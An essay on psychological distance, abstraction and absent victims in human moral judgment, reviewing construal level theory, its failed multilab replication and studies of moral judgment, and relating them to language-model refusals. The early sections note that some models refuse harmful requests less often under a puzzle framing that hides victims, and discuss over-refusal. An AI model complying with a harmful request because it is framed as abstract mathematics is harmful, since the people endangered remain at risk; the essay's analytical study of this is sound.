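# Psychological Distance, Abstraction and Absent Victims: Human Moral Judgment and Language-Model Refusals

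## What do distance, abstraction and an absent victim mean here?

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. Psychologists have long studied whether people judge an act differently when it seems distant in this sense, when they think of it in general terms, or when it harms nobody in particular. Similar questions have come up more recently for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that some models refuse less often when a request has a puzzle framing, which presents it as an abstract problem to solve and leaves out the people and consequences involved.

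Why would that lower refusals, and would the experiments on people have led anyone to expect it? The second question has no quick answer, because "distant" and "abstract" each cover several things, and the psychological theories about them do not all make the same prediction. One reason to answer yes is that a person absorbed in a formula can also lose sight of whom it affects.

### One decision in three descriptions

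A plant manager wants to save money by cutting safety inspections. The plant runs 50 a year at $1,000 each, and the manager is thinking of 20. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The first description is about a worker, Joan Pickett, who runs a press on the late shift. The guard on her press sometimes works loose, and an inspector usually catches it. With 20 inspections a year, a loose guard will stay loose for longer, and she may lose a finger.

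The second description does not include Joan Pickett. If the expected number of injuries a year is 10 divided by the number of inspections, cutting inspections from 50 to 20 raises expected injuries from 0.2 to 0.5 a year, or three more per decade.

For the third, suppose that each injury costs the plant $40,000 in claims and lost output. With *n* inspections, injuries cost $400,000/*n* a year, and the manager's problem is to choose *n* so as to minimise

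C(*n*) = *an* + *b*/*n*,

where *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 400,000. The slope of this function, *a* − *b*/*n*², reaches zero at *n* = √(*b*/*a*) = 20. Total cost there is $40,000 a year, against $58,000 at 50 inspections.

The function represents the workers only through *b*, which is the injury constant multiplied by the price of an injury. Someone given only the function, with *a* and *b* as unexplained constants, can find the right answer without learning that the problem concerns a factory. Yet a manager who reads off "20" and acts on it makes the same cut as before, and Joan Pickett still works at the same press.

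### Distance and construal level

An injury at the plant can be near or far in four ways. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people measure distance from themselves in the here and now, along the dimensions of time, space, social distance and hypotheticality. The injury may happen next week or in ten years, at the manager's own site or on another continent, to a friend or to a stranger. It may also be hypothetical, either because it is unlikely or because the whole plant is imaginary, as in a textbook exercise.

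Construal level is how abstractly (high level) or concretely (low level) a person represents a thing or an act. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) distinguishes the levels by how much the meaning of an event changes when a feature changes, which is more for high-level features than for low-level ones. High-level construals also tend to include why a person does something, and low-level ones how. A scientist may think of a morning's work as advancing science (high level) or as entering data (low level). *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

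Construal level theory holds that greater psychological distance leads people to represent things more abstractly, which in turn changes their judgments. Trope and Liberman attribute this to a habit that people overextend. They think people usually know few details of distant events, learn to think of them in outline, and continue to do so even when they have the same information about a near event and a distant one. Whether distance works this way is in serious doubt, since Calderon and colleagues found little sign of it in 11,775 participants.

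Even if the theory holds, it does not generally imply that distance makes wrongdoing seem more excusable. Trope and Liberman give the example of a student who copies in an exam, which can be construed abstractly as "cheating" or concretely as "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers". Assuming that the abstract construal is more negative, they predict that the act will seem worse from a greater distance. Most of the studies surveyed in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (2017) associate abstract thinking with stronger moral judgments, though there are inconsistencies.

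In the inspection example, much depends on which gist a person extracts. "Endangering the workforce" and "keeping costs down" are both high-level construals of the manager's decision, but they support opposite judgments of it. Because the theory ties high-level construals to the main goal of an act, a manager whose goal is a smaller budget could well adopt the second. The cost function *an* + *b*/*n* is abstract in another sense, because it removes the moral gist along with the details. Someone who has only the formula holds neither construal. An experiment that gets people to think "cheating" instead of "peeking" therefore tests something quite different from one that uses a puzzle framing, although both are called abstraction.

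### Identified, statistical and absent victims

An identified victim is a particular person who is harmed or at risk of harm. A statistical victim is known only as part of a number or a risk. The contrast goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, and *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens by quoting his 1968 example. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, many people will send small donations. If a report warns that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and slightly more people will die, few will donate. The identifiable-victim effect is psychologists' name for the tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need, and it has been hard to demonstrate in experiments.

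In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) treat a victim as identified if it is already settled who the victim is, even without a name, a face or a story. In their laboratory study, some participants kept $10 and could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Half of these givers drew their partner's number before deciding how much to share, and the rest drew it just afterwards. None of them ever learned who the partner was. By this standard, Joan Pickett's name and late shift are unnecessary, and "the worker now assigned to press 4" would identify her just as well.

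Ordinary descriptions never isolate that one fact. Jenni and Loewenstein list four differences between the two kinds of victim, any of which could explain why people treat them differently:

- Identified victims are more vivid, because people see pictures of them and hear their stories.
- Their deaths are usually certain if nobody acts, whereas statistical deaths are by definition a matter of probability.
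- They make up their whole reference group. A crash that kills all 120 people on board takes 120 out of 120, while the 120 people likely to die in crashes this year are 120 out of millions who fly.
- People decide about them after something has gone wrong, when questions of responsibility and blame are in the open. They decide about statistical victims beforehand.

The manager can still tell from the injury rate in the second description of the plant that somebody will get hurt, but not from the bare cost function. A victim is absent in this sense when an act endangers people and its description doesn't mention them, even as a number. Research on the identifiable-victim effect mostly compares one person with many, so it is only indirect evidence about the difference between mentioning a victim and mentioning none. It also concerns giving help, whereas a refusal means declining to take part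 in harm.

### Noticing the moral side

Moral salience is how readily whoever is judging or acting notices the moral side of a situation. The philosopher Barbara Herman uses the phrase more precisely. According to Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu, who disputes her view, she claims that "rules of moral salience" structure what a person perceives as moral.

Ethical fading happens when people lose sight of the moral side of a decision while making it. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, trace it to self-deception, in which people act out of self-interest while falsely believing they have kept to their principles. They name four things that contribute to it: euphemism, the slippery slope, errors in perceiving causes, and constraints that come from how people picture themselves. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, a University of Texas glossary entry, it happens when people focus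 on some other aspect of a decision, such as profitability or winning. A manager who focuses on the $18,000 saving and speaks of "streamlining the maintenance schedule" fits both accounts. The manager's wording and focus have changed, but the plant is no further away and Joan Pickett is still in it.

Fading can happen only if the moral side was visible to begin with. The manager knows what *b* contains and can lose sight of it, but a consultant who receives only the function never knew, so a failure to object would be ignorance. Puzzle framings given to language models can fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how much of the harmful purpose a careful reader could work out from the problem. The motive also differs, because Tenbrunsel and Messick describe people who stand to gain from not noticing, while a model that answers a request has no budget of its own to protect.

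### Refusals and the models that produce them

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Safety training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. Typically, people or other models write or score sample answers, and the training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. The model therefore learns to refuse from examples, which cover some kinds of phrasing far better than others.

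The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a model declines. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests in the set. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request contains an alarming word, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. You can't tell from a single refusal whether the cause was the request's harmful purpose, its mention of someone who would suffer, or one word in it.

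A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers can check whether that reasoning mentions the people at risk. This is useful evidence, though the written reasoning may not be a complete record of what produced the answer.

### What a puzzle framing changes

The three descriptions of the inspections differ in at least six respects.

| | Joan Pickett | Expected injuries | Cost function |
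|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance | a worker at this plant, soon | some worker, some year | no time, place or person |
| Abstraction | a press, a loose guard | a yearly rate | a relation between symbols |
| Victim | identified | statistical | absent |
| Consequences | a lost finger | a count of injuries | hidden inside a constant |
| Wording | "guard", "lose a finger" | "injuries" | no alarming word |
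| Task | decide whether to cut | decide whether to cut | solve for *n* |

The last row is easy to overlook. The first two descriptions leave the manager a choice, and one option is to say no. The cost function comes with a question that has a correct answer, and a person or model that tries to find it is doing mathematics. Refusing would look odd to anyone who saw only the page.

Suppose a model declines to plan the cut when the request mentions Joan Pickett and complies when it receives the function. We can't tell from that result alone which row of the table was responsible. Jenni and Loewenstein made the same complaint about research on victims, in which writers had treated several differences as a simple dichotomy. The remedy in both cases is to change one thing at a time. An experimenter could leave the algebra unchanged and add a sentence explaining that *b* stands for injuries, which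 restores the consequences without changing the task. Or the experimenter could keep Joan Pickett in the request and ask only for the value of *n*. Small and Loewenstein's experiment is a good example, since its two halves differed only in when the draw of numbers took place.

### How large is an effect?

In experiments on people, researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the mean). Suppose one group reads about Joan Pickett, another reads the injury rate, and both rate the cut from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong). If the means are 5.15 and 5.00 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.15/1.5 = 0.10. If we pick one reader at random from each group, the reader from the group with the higher mean gives the higher rating about 53% of the time,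 only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

The 53% figure is based on the assumption that ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If we pick one reader at random from each group, the gap between their ratings then averages d standard deviations, with a spread of √2 standard deviations. The chance that the reader from the higher-rated group gives the higher rating is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point. At d = 0.5 the chance is 64%. Small effects also require large studies. A researcher needs roughly 1,570 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting d = 0.10 at the usual 5% threshold.

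Refusals are yes-or-no outcomes, so studies of models usually report refusal rates and differences in percentage points. A common conversion based on the odds of refusing turns a fall from 90% to 50% into a d of about 1.2. Comparing that figure with human results is rough at best, because a human d reflects variation between people, while refusals vary largely between requests.

A construal level theory experiment on distance in time found an effect of d = 0.92, which means a random member of the higher-scoring group would score above a random member of the other group about 74% of the time. Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people and found d = 0.08, or about 52%.

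## Does distance make people think more abstractly?

The experiment whose effect shrank from d = 0.92 to d = 0.08 tested only the first half of construal level theory, the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly. If that claim is false, distance might still change people's judgments, but not for the reason the theory gives.

### Why distance should lead to abstraction

According to the theory, abstract features change less with distance than concrete ones do. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of asking someone to "play a CD", which works only in times and places that have CDs, and with people who own some. "Play some music" keeps its meaning across many more times, places and people, since the listener can comply with an mp3 or a guitar. Someone thinking about next year, or about a stranger, can't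 be sure which details will hold, so it is safer to use a representation that leaves them out. Because all four kinds of distance start from the same point, the theory predicts that each should make people think more abstractly.

This is a good reason to think abstractly about distant things, but it doesn't follow that people do, particularly when the details are unlikely to change. Locking the front door next year will probably involve the same key and lock as locking it tomorrow.

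### The Behavior Identification Form

Psychologists usually measure construal level with the Behavior Identification Form, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday acts, such as painting a room, paying the rent or having a cavity filled, and offers two descriptions of each, one based on its steps and one on its purpose. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of purpose descriptions they choose, and researchers treat a higher score as a sign of more abstract thinking.

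The Behavior Identification Form covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. Thinking of a homemade blueberry pie as "a dessert" is also a high-level construal, but the form has no question about categories. It does detect differences in how abstractly people are thinking. Before their replication, Calderon and colleagues tested five measures by asking people to imagine events in either abstract or concrete terms. Only the form worked as intended, with a difference of d = 1.42. At that size, a random person who has been thinking abstractly outscores one who has been thinking concretely about 84% of the time.

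### The early experiments

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the 25 acts either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group chose more purpose descriptions, with d = 0.92 and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.18 to 1.66. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues ran a similar test of spatial distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment either just outside the city, under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students then chose descriptions for 13 acts they might perform there. The Los Angeles group chose more purpose descriptions, with d = 0.55 and an interval from 0.06 to 1.03.

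Wakslak and colleagues led people to believe they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of having to take a test in which they would identify objects from fragmented pictures. Those who thought the test was unlikely did better on the practice items, which the researchers took as a sign that they were attending to the whole rather than the parts.

By 2015, Soderberg and colleagues had pooled 125 studies of the direct effect of distance on construal level in a meta-analysis. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.475, with an interval from 0.405 to 0.545. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.) The average effect in social psychology is about 0.43, so this looked like an ordinary, sound finding.

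### The missing failures

The accuracy of a pooled average depends on which studies go into it. In an experiment with 32 people split into two equal groups, a difference has to reach about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. If researchers mostly publish significant results, published experiments of that size will report large effects even if the true effect is small or zero.

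According to Calderon and colleagues, the median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants. An experiment of that size reaches significance only if the observed effect is at least about d = 0.48, almost exactly the average of 0.475 that Soderberg and colleagues found. The match could be a coincidence, but if the true effect were 0.475, around half of the experiments with 70 people should have failed to reach significance, and there should be many such failures on record.

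Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data in a 2024 preprint and found far more positive results than the studies' average power could produce. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The reanalysis used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over many statistical models, including some that assume there is no effect and some that assume journals favour significant results. The corrected estimate of the direct effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

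Replication Index, a blog that assesses how far psychologists' published results can be trusted, has criticized this method. It argues that robust Bayesian estimates can be pulled toward zero twice, once by assumptions about how large a real effect would be and again by the weight given to models with no effect. An estimate near zero is then weak evidence that the true effect is near zero. But the blog is also critical of construal level theory. Its *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) estimated that only 14% of all tests run on the theory, published or not, would come out significant. Since 5% of tests come out significant by chance when there is no real effect, up to 31% of the published significant results could be false positives. The analysis mixed real tests of the theory with incidental ones, so the figure for the theory itself could be higher.

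No correction can recover unpublished experiments. Large new experiments avoid this problem if their results are published regardless of the outcome. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already repeated two experiments on likelihood with 115 and 120 people, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals, and found no effect in either.

### The 2026 multilab replication

Calderon and colleagues then organised a much larger test. Of the 95 laboratories that signed up, 78 supplied data, covering 27 countries and regions and 15 languages. The 11,775 participants were mostly students, and about two-thirds of them took part in a laboratory rather than online. The project was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected any data.

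Each participant took part in one of four experiments and received either the near or the far version. The experiments on time and space were close copies of the 1998 and 2006 studies, adapted to each country. In Gothenburg, for example, the imaginary apartment was either just outside the city or just outside Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. The researchers found no suitable original for social distance or likelihood, so they designed new experiments on the same pattern. In the experiment on social distance, a British woman of 24 might imagine the acts being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and shares none of them. In the experiment on likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a job, and the chance of the friend getting it was either 95% or 5%.

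| Distance | Near and far versions | Original d | 2026 d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow / next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | own city / distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | similar / dissimilar person | no direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 95% / 5% chance | no direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

A positive number means that people chose more purpose descriptions in the far version, as the theory predicts. Only time had an effect in that direction that was distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 purpose descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and the 1998 experiment had 32. Five of the 19 acts clearly showed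 the effect, but another five clearly showed the opposite.

Calderon and colleagues found little sign that the effect is strong in some places and absent in others. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and country, language and online testing made no detectable difference. The effect was also no larger in laboratories whose participants perceived a wider gap between the near and far versions.

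### Why social distance came out backwards

The social result is the largest of the four and the hardest to reconcile with the theory, since people chose fewer purpose descriptions for the dissimilar stranger. The likely reason, which a reviewer had foreseen before the study began, is that the abstract options on the form tend to sound better than the concrete ones, so the form measures valence (how positive or negative something seems) along with abstraction. When Calderon and colleagues asked about 300 people to rate the options one at a time, the abstract ones were rated more positive by d = 0.67. When about 300 others compared the options directly, the difference was d = 0.75.

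Someone who likes the sound of Hannah may therefore pick the more flattering description of what she does. On this form the flattering one is usually the abstract one, so Hannah's score goes up even if nobody thinks about her more abstractly than about Paul.

Some acts have a wide gap in pleasantness between their two descriptions and others have almost none, which allows a test. Calderon and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the effect of distance could depend on the size of this gap, *v*. For social distance, the change in the log odds of choosing the abstract option was approximately

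0.01 − 0.34*v*.

When the descriptions are equally pleasant, *v* is 0 and the change is 0.01 (d = 0.006). When *v* is 1, the change is −0.33 (d of about −0.18). The reversed effect comes entirely from acts where one description is nicer than the other.

The theory predicts that social distance raises scores, but the corrected effect is about zero, so the correction removes the evidence against the theory without providing evidence for it. The gap ranged from −0.05 to 1.51 across acts, so the estimate for *v* = 0 also depends on the fitted line being accurate at the low end of the data. The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to d = 0.12. It hardly changed the effects of space (0.03, down from 0.04) and likelihood (0.03).

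### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory replied in the same journal with a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They cite recent preregistered studies with adequate samples that do find the effect, and attribute the failure to find it here to the way Calderon and colleagues ran the project. They object that many participants were inattentive, some were not tested in their native language, and some translations lost the intended meaning. They also describe the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or confounded with valence.

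Inattention alone can't explain a drop from 0.92 to 0.08, though it was common. At the end of the experiment, 17% of participants could not correctly say what they had been asked to imagine, and in the experiment on time 21% could not. If 21% of people ignored the instruction completely and everyone else responded as strongly as in 1998, the effect would still be about 0.72. Excluding those who failed the check left the estimate at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero.

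Complaints about language are harder to assess. The laboratories had each translation independently translated back into English to catch errors, and the effect did not vary by language. But that comparison wouldn't reveal a problem with students who took the test in their second language, since any laboratory could have had such students. The objection that the manipulations were weak is stronger against the new experiments than against the one on time, which used "tomorrow" and "next year" as Liberman and Trope had.

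The commentators' strongest point is that in the manipulation checks, which were meant to confirm that the far versions felt far, participants never rated the version they had received. They rated one from another of the four experiments, after reading an explanation of that kind of distance. Their ratings of near and far versions differed strongly, by d = 0.98 for time and up to 1.98 for likelihood. This shows that people agree next year is further off than tomorrow, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone felt that distance while choosing between two descriptions of brushing their teeth.

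The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both showing an effect of time. The two sides therefore disagree more about the size of this effect than about whether it exists, since Calderon and colleagues found one too. They also mention research suggesting that a modified version of the form gives larger and more reliable effects of time. That would help the theory if it holds up, but the theory makes the same prediction for the other three distances, so a success confined to time would leave most of it unsupported. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, also raises questions about design and measurement, and recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates rather than declaring them successes or failures.

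The objections to one questionnaire and one set of translations don't apply to every failed replication. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported an attempt to replicate 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, or roughly d = 0.20. These figures come from a conference abstract that doesn't identify the 20 studies, so we can't tell how many tested whether distance leads to abstraction and how many tested the supposed consequences. They deserve less weight than the multilab results, but they suggest that the theory's replication problems extend beyond the Behavior Identification Form.

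### What remains if the link is weak

Suppose distance does raise abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction shifts a moral judgment by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong influence. Distance would then change the judgment by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations through abstraction. Detecting that would take nearly 20,000 participants. So when a modest experiment finds that distance has a large effect on judgment, either the finding is wrong or most of the effect arises in some other way. For example, people may care less about strangers or give less weight to harm that probably won't happen.

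Abstract wording doesn't depend on distance. A description that gives only the plant's injury rate or cost function leaves out Joan Pickett, however near the manager is to her. By varying the wording directly, experimenters can separately test whether such a description changes moral judgments. The effect of d = 1.42 on the Behavior Identification Form shows that direct instructions can change how people describe acts, although some participants may just have given the answers the instructions seemed to call for.

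Experiments on wording also have the problem that Calderon and colleagues found in the form. More abstract descriptions are often more pleasant too. "Streamlining the maintenance schedule" is both more abstract and more pleasant than "skipping 30 checks on the presses", so if people judge the cut less harshly when they read the first description, either difference could be the reason.

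## Does an abstract description make a wrong seem worse or milder?

Two teams of psychologists tested whether distance or abstract thinking changes moral judgment, and got opposite results using largely the same stories. One found that wrongs seem worse from a distance, while the other found that they seem milder to people who have just been thinking in general terms. A third team repeated experiments from both and got some results in each direction.

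### Why it could go either way

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, treat moral principles as abstract, high-level construals. The principle that incest is wrong applies to any siblings, while the fact that one pair used contraception applies only to that pair. If distance leads people to think in high-level terms, they should give the principle more weight and the mitigating detail less, and so judge distant wrongs more harshly. They should also judge distant good deeds more favorably, because they will overlook details that detract from the deeds, such as a donor's gain from the publicity.

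The opposite prediction is that a concrete description makes a wrong seem worse, because people can picture a concrete event more easily, and an event they can picture tends to seem more real and upset them more. On this view, someone who hears about Joan Pickett's finger will judge the cut in inspections more harshly than someone who hears that it "compromises workplace safety".

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of removing details depends on what the details are. Suppose a judgment is a weighted average,

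*J* = *wP* + (1 − *w*)*D*,

where *P* is the verdict that the principle alone would give, *D* is the verdict that the details alone would give, and *w* is the weight on the principle, which rises with distance. (This is a simplification of the theory, and the numbers here are invented.) On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), let *P* be −5 and let the details excuse the act, so that *D* is 0. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the judgment from −2.5 to −4, so the act looks worse. Now let the principle be mild, with *P* at −2, and the details ugly, with *D* at −5. The same increase in *w* moves the judgment from −3.5 to −2.6, so the act looks better.

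Nearly all the details in Eyal and colleagues' stories excused the wrongdoing, whereas the details that a puzzle framing leaves out of a harmful request to a language model usually make the request look worse.

### Eyal, Liberman and Trope's four studies

Eyal and colleagues took most of their stories from earlier work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others. The stories describe taboo acts that, as told, hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up a worn-out national flag and cleans her house with the rags. In another, a family eats its dead dog. In a third, a brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and agree not to do it again.

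The first study examined how people describe such acts. According to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, participants who imagined the flag story in the distant future tended to choose "desecrating a national symbol" over "cutting a flag into rags". The format resembles the Behavior Identification Form, but here the abstract option sounds worse, so a preference for pleasant descriptions can't explain the result, though it might explain results on the form.

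In the second study, 58 participants imagined the flag, dog and incest stories happening either tomorrow or next year and rated each from −5 to +5. The next-year group judged the acts more harshly. Eyal's team later shared its data with Žeželj and Jokić, and the pooled figures in their paper, *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), allow a rough reconstruction of the means. If the groups were of equal size, the original participants' average ratings were about −4.1 for next year and −3.4 for tomorrow.

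In the third study, 40 people judged six acts, including breaking a promise to a dying parent and pushing a child off a swing. Half focused on their own thoughts and feelings, and half took the viewpoint of a specific person they knew. Those who took the other person's viewpoint judged the acts more harshly. This is an odd way to create distance, because their harsher judgments may only reflect a belief that the person they had in mind is strict.

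The fourth study, with 47 participants, was about good deeds with a compromising detail, such as a fashion company that gives to the poor and sells more clothes as a result. *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* reports that people found such acts more virtuous when they were further off in time. The same kind of reconstruction gives ratings of about 4.7 for acts set next year and 4.0 for acts set tomorrow, on a scale from 1 to 7.

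None of the three judgment studies measured whether people in the distant group were thinking more abstractly, and the multilab replication has since made it hard to assume that they were.

### Gong and Medin's reversal

Han Gong and Douglas Medin, of Northwestern University, set out to extend these findings. They reasoned that if distance works by making people think abstractly, then prompting abstract thinking without distance should have the same effect. In 2012 they published four experiments testing this, and the effect was the opposite in all four.

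Their main tool was a how-or-why task. Participants began with "improve and maintain health". Half wrote why they would do that, then why they would do whatever they had just written, and so on, giving increasingly general reasons. The other half wrote how they would do it, then how they would do that, giving increasingly specific steps. Everyone then judged the same stories in what looked like a separate study.

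| Experiment | People | Task beforehand | Acts judged | Concrete group | Abstract group | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | how or why | flag, dog, incest, exam cheating | 3.67 | 2.55 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 46 | how or why | abandoning a dangerously drunk friend; betraying a friend | 4.52 | 4.17 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 32 | how or why | two self-sacrificing acts | 4.75 | 4.03 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 42 | examples or categories | as in experiment 1 | 3.45 | 2.64 | 0.77 |

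Higher numbers mean harsher judgments of wrongs and more admiring judgments of good deeds. The scales differed between experiments, and the d values are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. In one of the good deeds in experiment 3, a student left her university and worked full time so that her parents could support her sister, and let them think she had wanted to come home.

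In experiment 2, participants also wrote down what they remembered of the stories. Those who had answered "why" questions used more abstract words, which is some evidence that the how-or-why task changed how they were thinking. Experiment 4 replaced that task with one in which some participants named categories that dogs, birds and fish belong to, and others named examples of each.

Gong and Medin then repeated Eyal and colleagues' experiment on time with 36 students. They found the reverse again, with a mean harshness of 3.48 for tomorrow and 2.04 for next year. (The published text attaches these means to the wrong groups, but only this order fits the result it states.)

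The samples were very small, as in the early experiments on distance, so four significant results out of four is suspicious unless the true effects are very large. When Tal Eyal repeated two of the experiments in Israel, the how-or-why task gave a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant, and the category task gave little or no difference.

### The Belgrade replications

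Working with psychology students in Belgrade, Žeželj and Jokić repeated three of Eyal and colleagues' studies and Gong and Medin's first experiment. Both original teams supplied their materials. Žeželj and Jokić registered their plan in advance, and the people running the sessions did not know the hypothesis.

| What varied | People | Near or concrete | Far or abstract | g | g with earlier data added |
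|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, three wrongs | 116 | −2.44 | −2.32 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Own or another's viewpoint, six wrongs | 105 | 3.47 | 3.91 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Time, three good deeds | 84 | 4.87 | 4.55 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| How or why, four wrongs | 48 | −1.72 | −0.83 | −0.68 | −0.46 |

A positive g means that judgments were more extreme in the far or abstract version, as Eyal and colleagues predicted. Ratings of wrongs run from −5 (worst) to +5 in the first and last rows and from 1 to 5 (worst) in the second. Ratings of good deeds run from 1 to 7 (most virtuous).

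Time had no systematic effect. Taking another person's viewpoint made people harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found, and "why" questions made them milder, as Gong and Medin had found. The effect of viewpoint is the best supported. The data were about 14 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none, compared with less than 3 times for the how-or-why task.

The −0.46 in the last row is calculated from the published means and standard deviations, but Žeželj and Jokić report −0.34. Their confidence intervals are also too narrow in three of the four experiments. For the good deeds, their interval excludes zero even though the test gave p = 0.23. For the effect of viewpoint, the usual calculation gives an interval from about 0.2 to 1.0, so the effect could be small or very large.

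Žeželj and Jokić describe their replications as high-powered, but they chose the sample sizes to have a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. For the how-or-why task, that meant an effect slightly above d = 1. If the true effect of time on the judgment of wrongs was d = 0.3, a study with their 116 students had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The result rules out an effect of time as large as the original study suggested, but not a modest one.

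Another difficulty, shown by the flag story, is that distance can't make people rely more on a principle they don't hold. Israeli participants rated the woman's act at −2.48 on average and Americans at −0.83, while the Serbian students gave it +0.59. Žeželj and Jokić had written in their plan that they expected some difference of this kind.

### What does asking "why" do?

The journal printed replies from both of the original teams. In *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, Gong and Medin argued that the effect of the how-or-why task looks fairly robust, since three groups in three countries had found it. They were less sure about the effect of time, because no study of time and moral judgment had checked whether thinking about next year made people think more abstractly, and people in different cultures may think about the future differently. They also suggested that culture affects whether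 a detail such as contraception sounds like a mitigating fact or a poor excuse. That could explain why the results differed between countries, but nobody had predicted the pattern.

Eyal, Liberman and Trope had a more specific explanation and tested it in their own reply. Asking why someone did something is meant to direct attention to the act's purpose, but when the act is strange, it may prompt a search for explanations instead. Asked why two siblings slept together, you may think "because they loved each other" sooner than "because they were sinful". If so, the question brings excuses to mind, and Gong and Medin's abstract condition had the opposite of its intended effect.

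Eighty-three students read the flag, dog and incest stories and were asked to think about why the person did it, how the person did it, or neither. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they had thought about the broken principle and how much about the circumstances.

| | How | Why | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought about the principle | 3.61 | 3.38 | 3.63 |
| Thought about the circumstances | 2.32 | 2.82 | 2.33 |
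| Judgment of the act (−5 is worst) | −3.54 | −2.67 | −2.81 |

As Eyal and colleagues expected, the "why" group thought more about circumstances than the "how" group and judged the acts less harshly, though the difference in judgment fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). The uninstructed group fits their explanation less well, because it thought about circumstances much less than the "why" group but judged the acts almost the same way. The "how" group was harsher than the uninstructed group, even though the two gave nearly identical answers about principle and circumstances. This suggests that asking "how" made people stricter, which is closer to the idea that concrete thinking makes an act more vivid. With about 28 people per group, neither explanation is secure.

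This study also differs from the one it was meant to explain, in which Gong and Medin's participants had answered "why" about their own health, not about incest. In their rejoinder, Žeželj and Jokić called for a test in which people do the how-or-why task on an unrelated subject and then report what they thought about while judging. The explanation also doesn't cover the experiment with dogs, birds and fish, in which nobody asked "why", although that is the result Eyal couldn't repeat.

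Žeželj and Jokić tried Eyal and colleagues' design on good deeds with 107 students. The "why" group found the acts less virtuous (4.47 out of 7) than the "how" group (4.87) or the uninstructed group (5.06). Again the "why" group reported thinking somewhat more about circumstances, but the difference was not reliable. Žeželj and Jokić suggested that a "why" question can be about a goal or a cause, and that in moral cases people may take it to be about a cause. Answering "why" about a moral act may therefore not be abstract thinking in the theory's sense.

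### Blame in principle and blame in a case

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found a larger contrast between abstract and concrete than any of these in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They described a universe in which everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. One group was asked whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for anything, and 86% said no. Another group read about a man in the same universe who sets a device to burn down his house and kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

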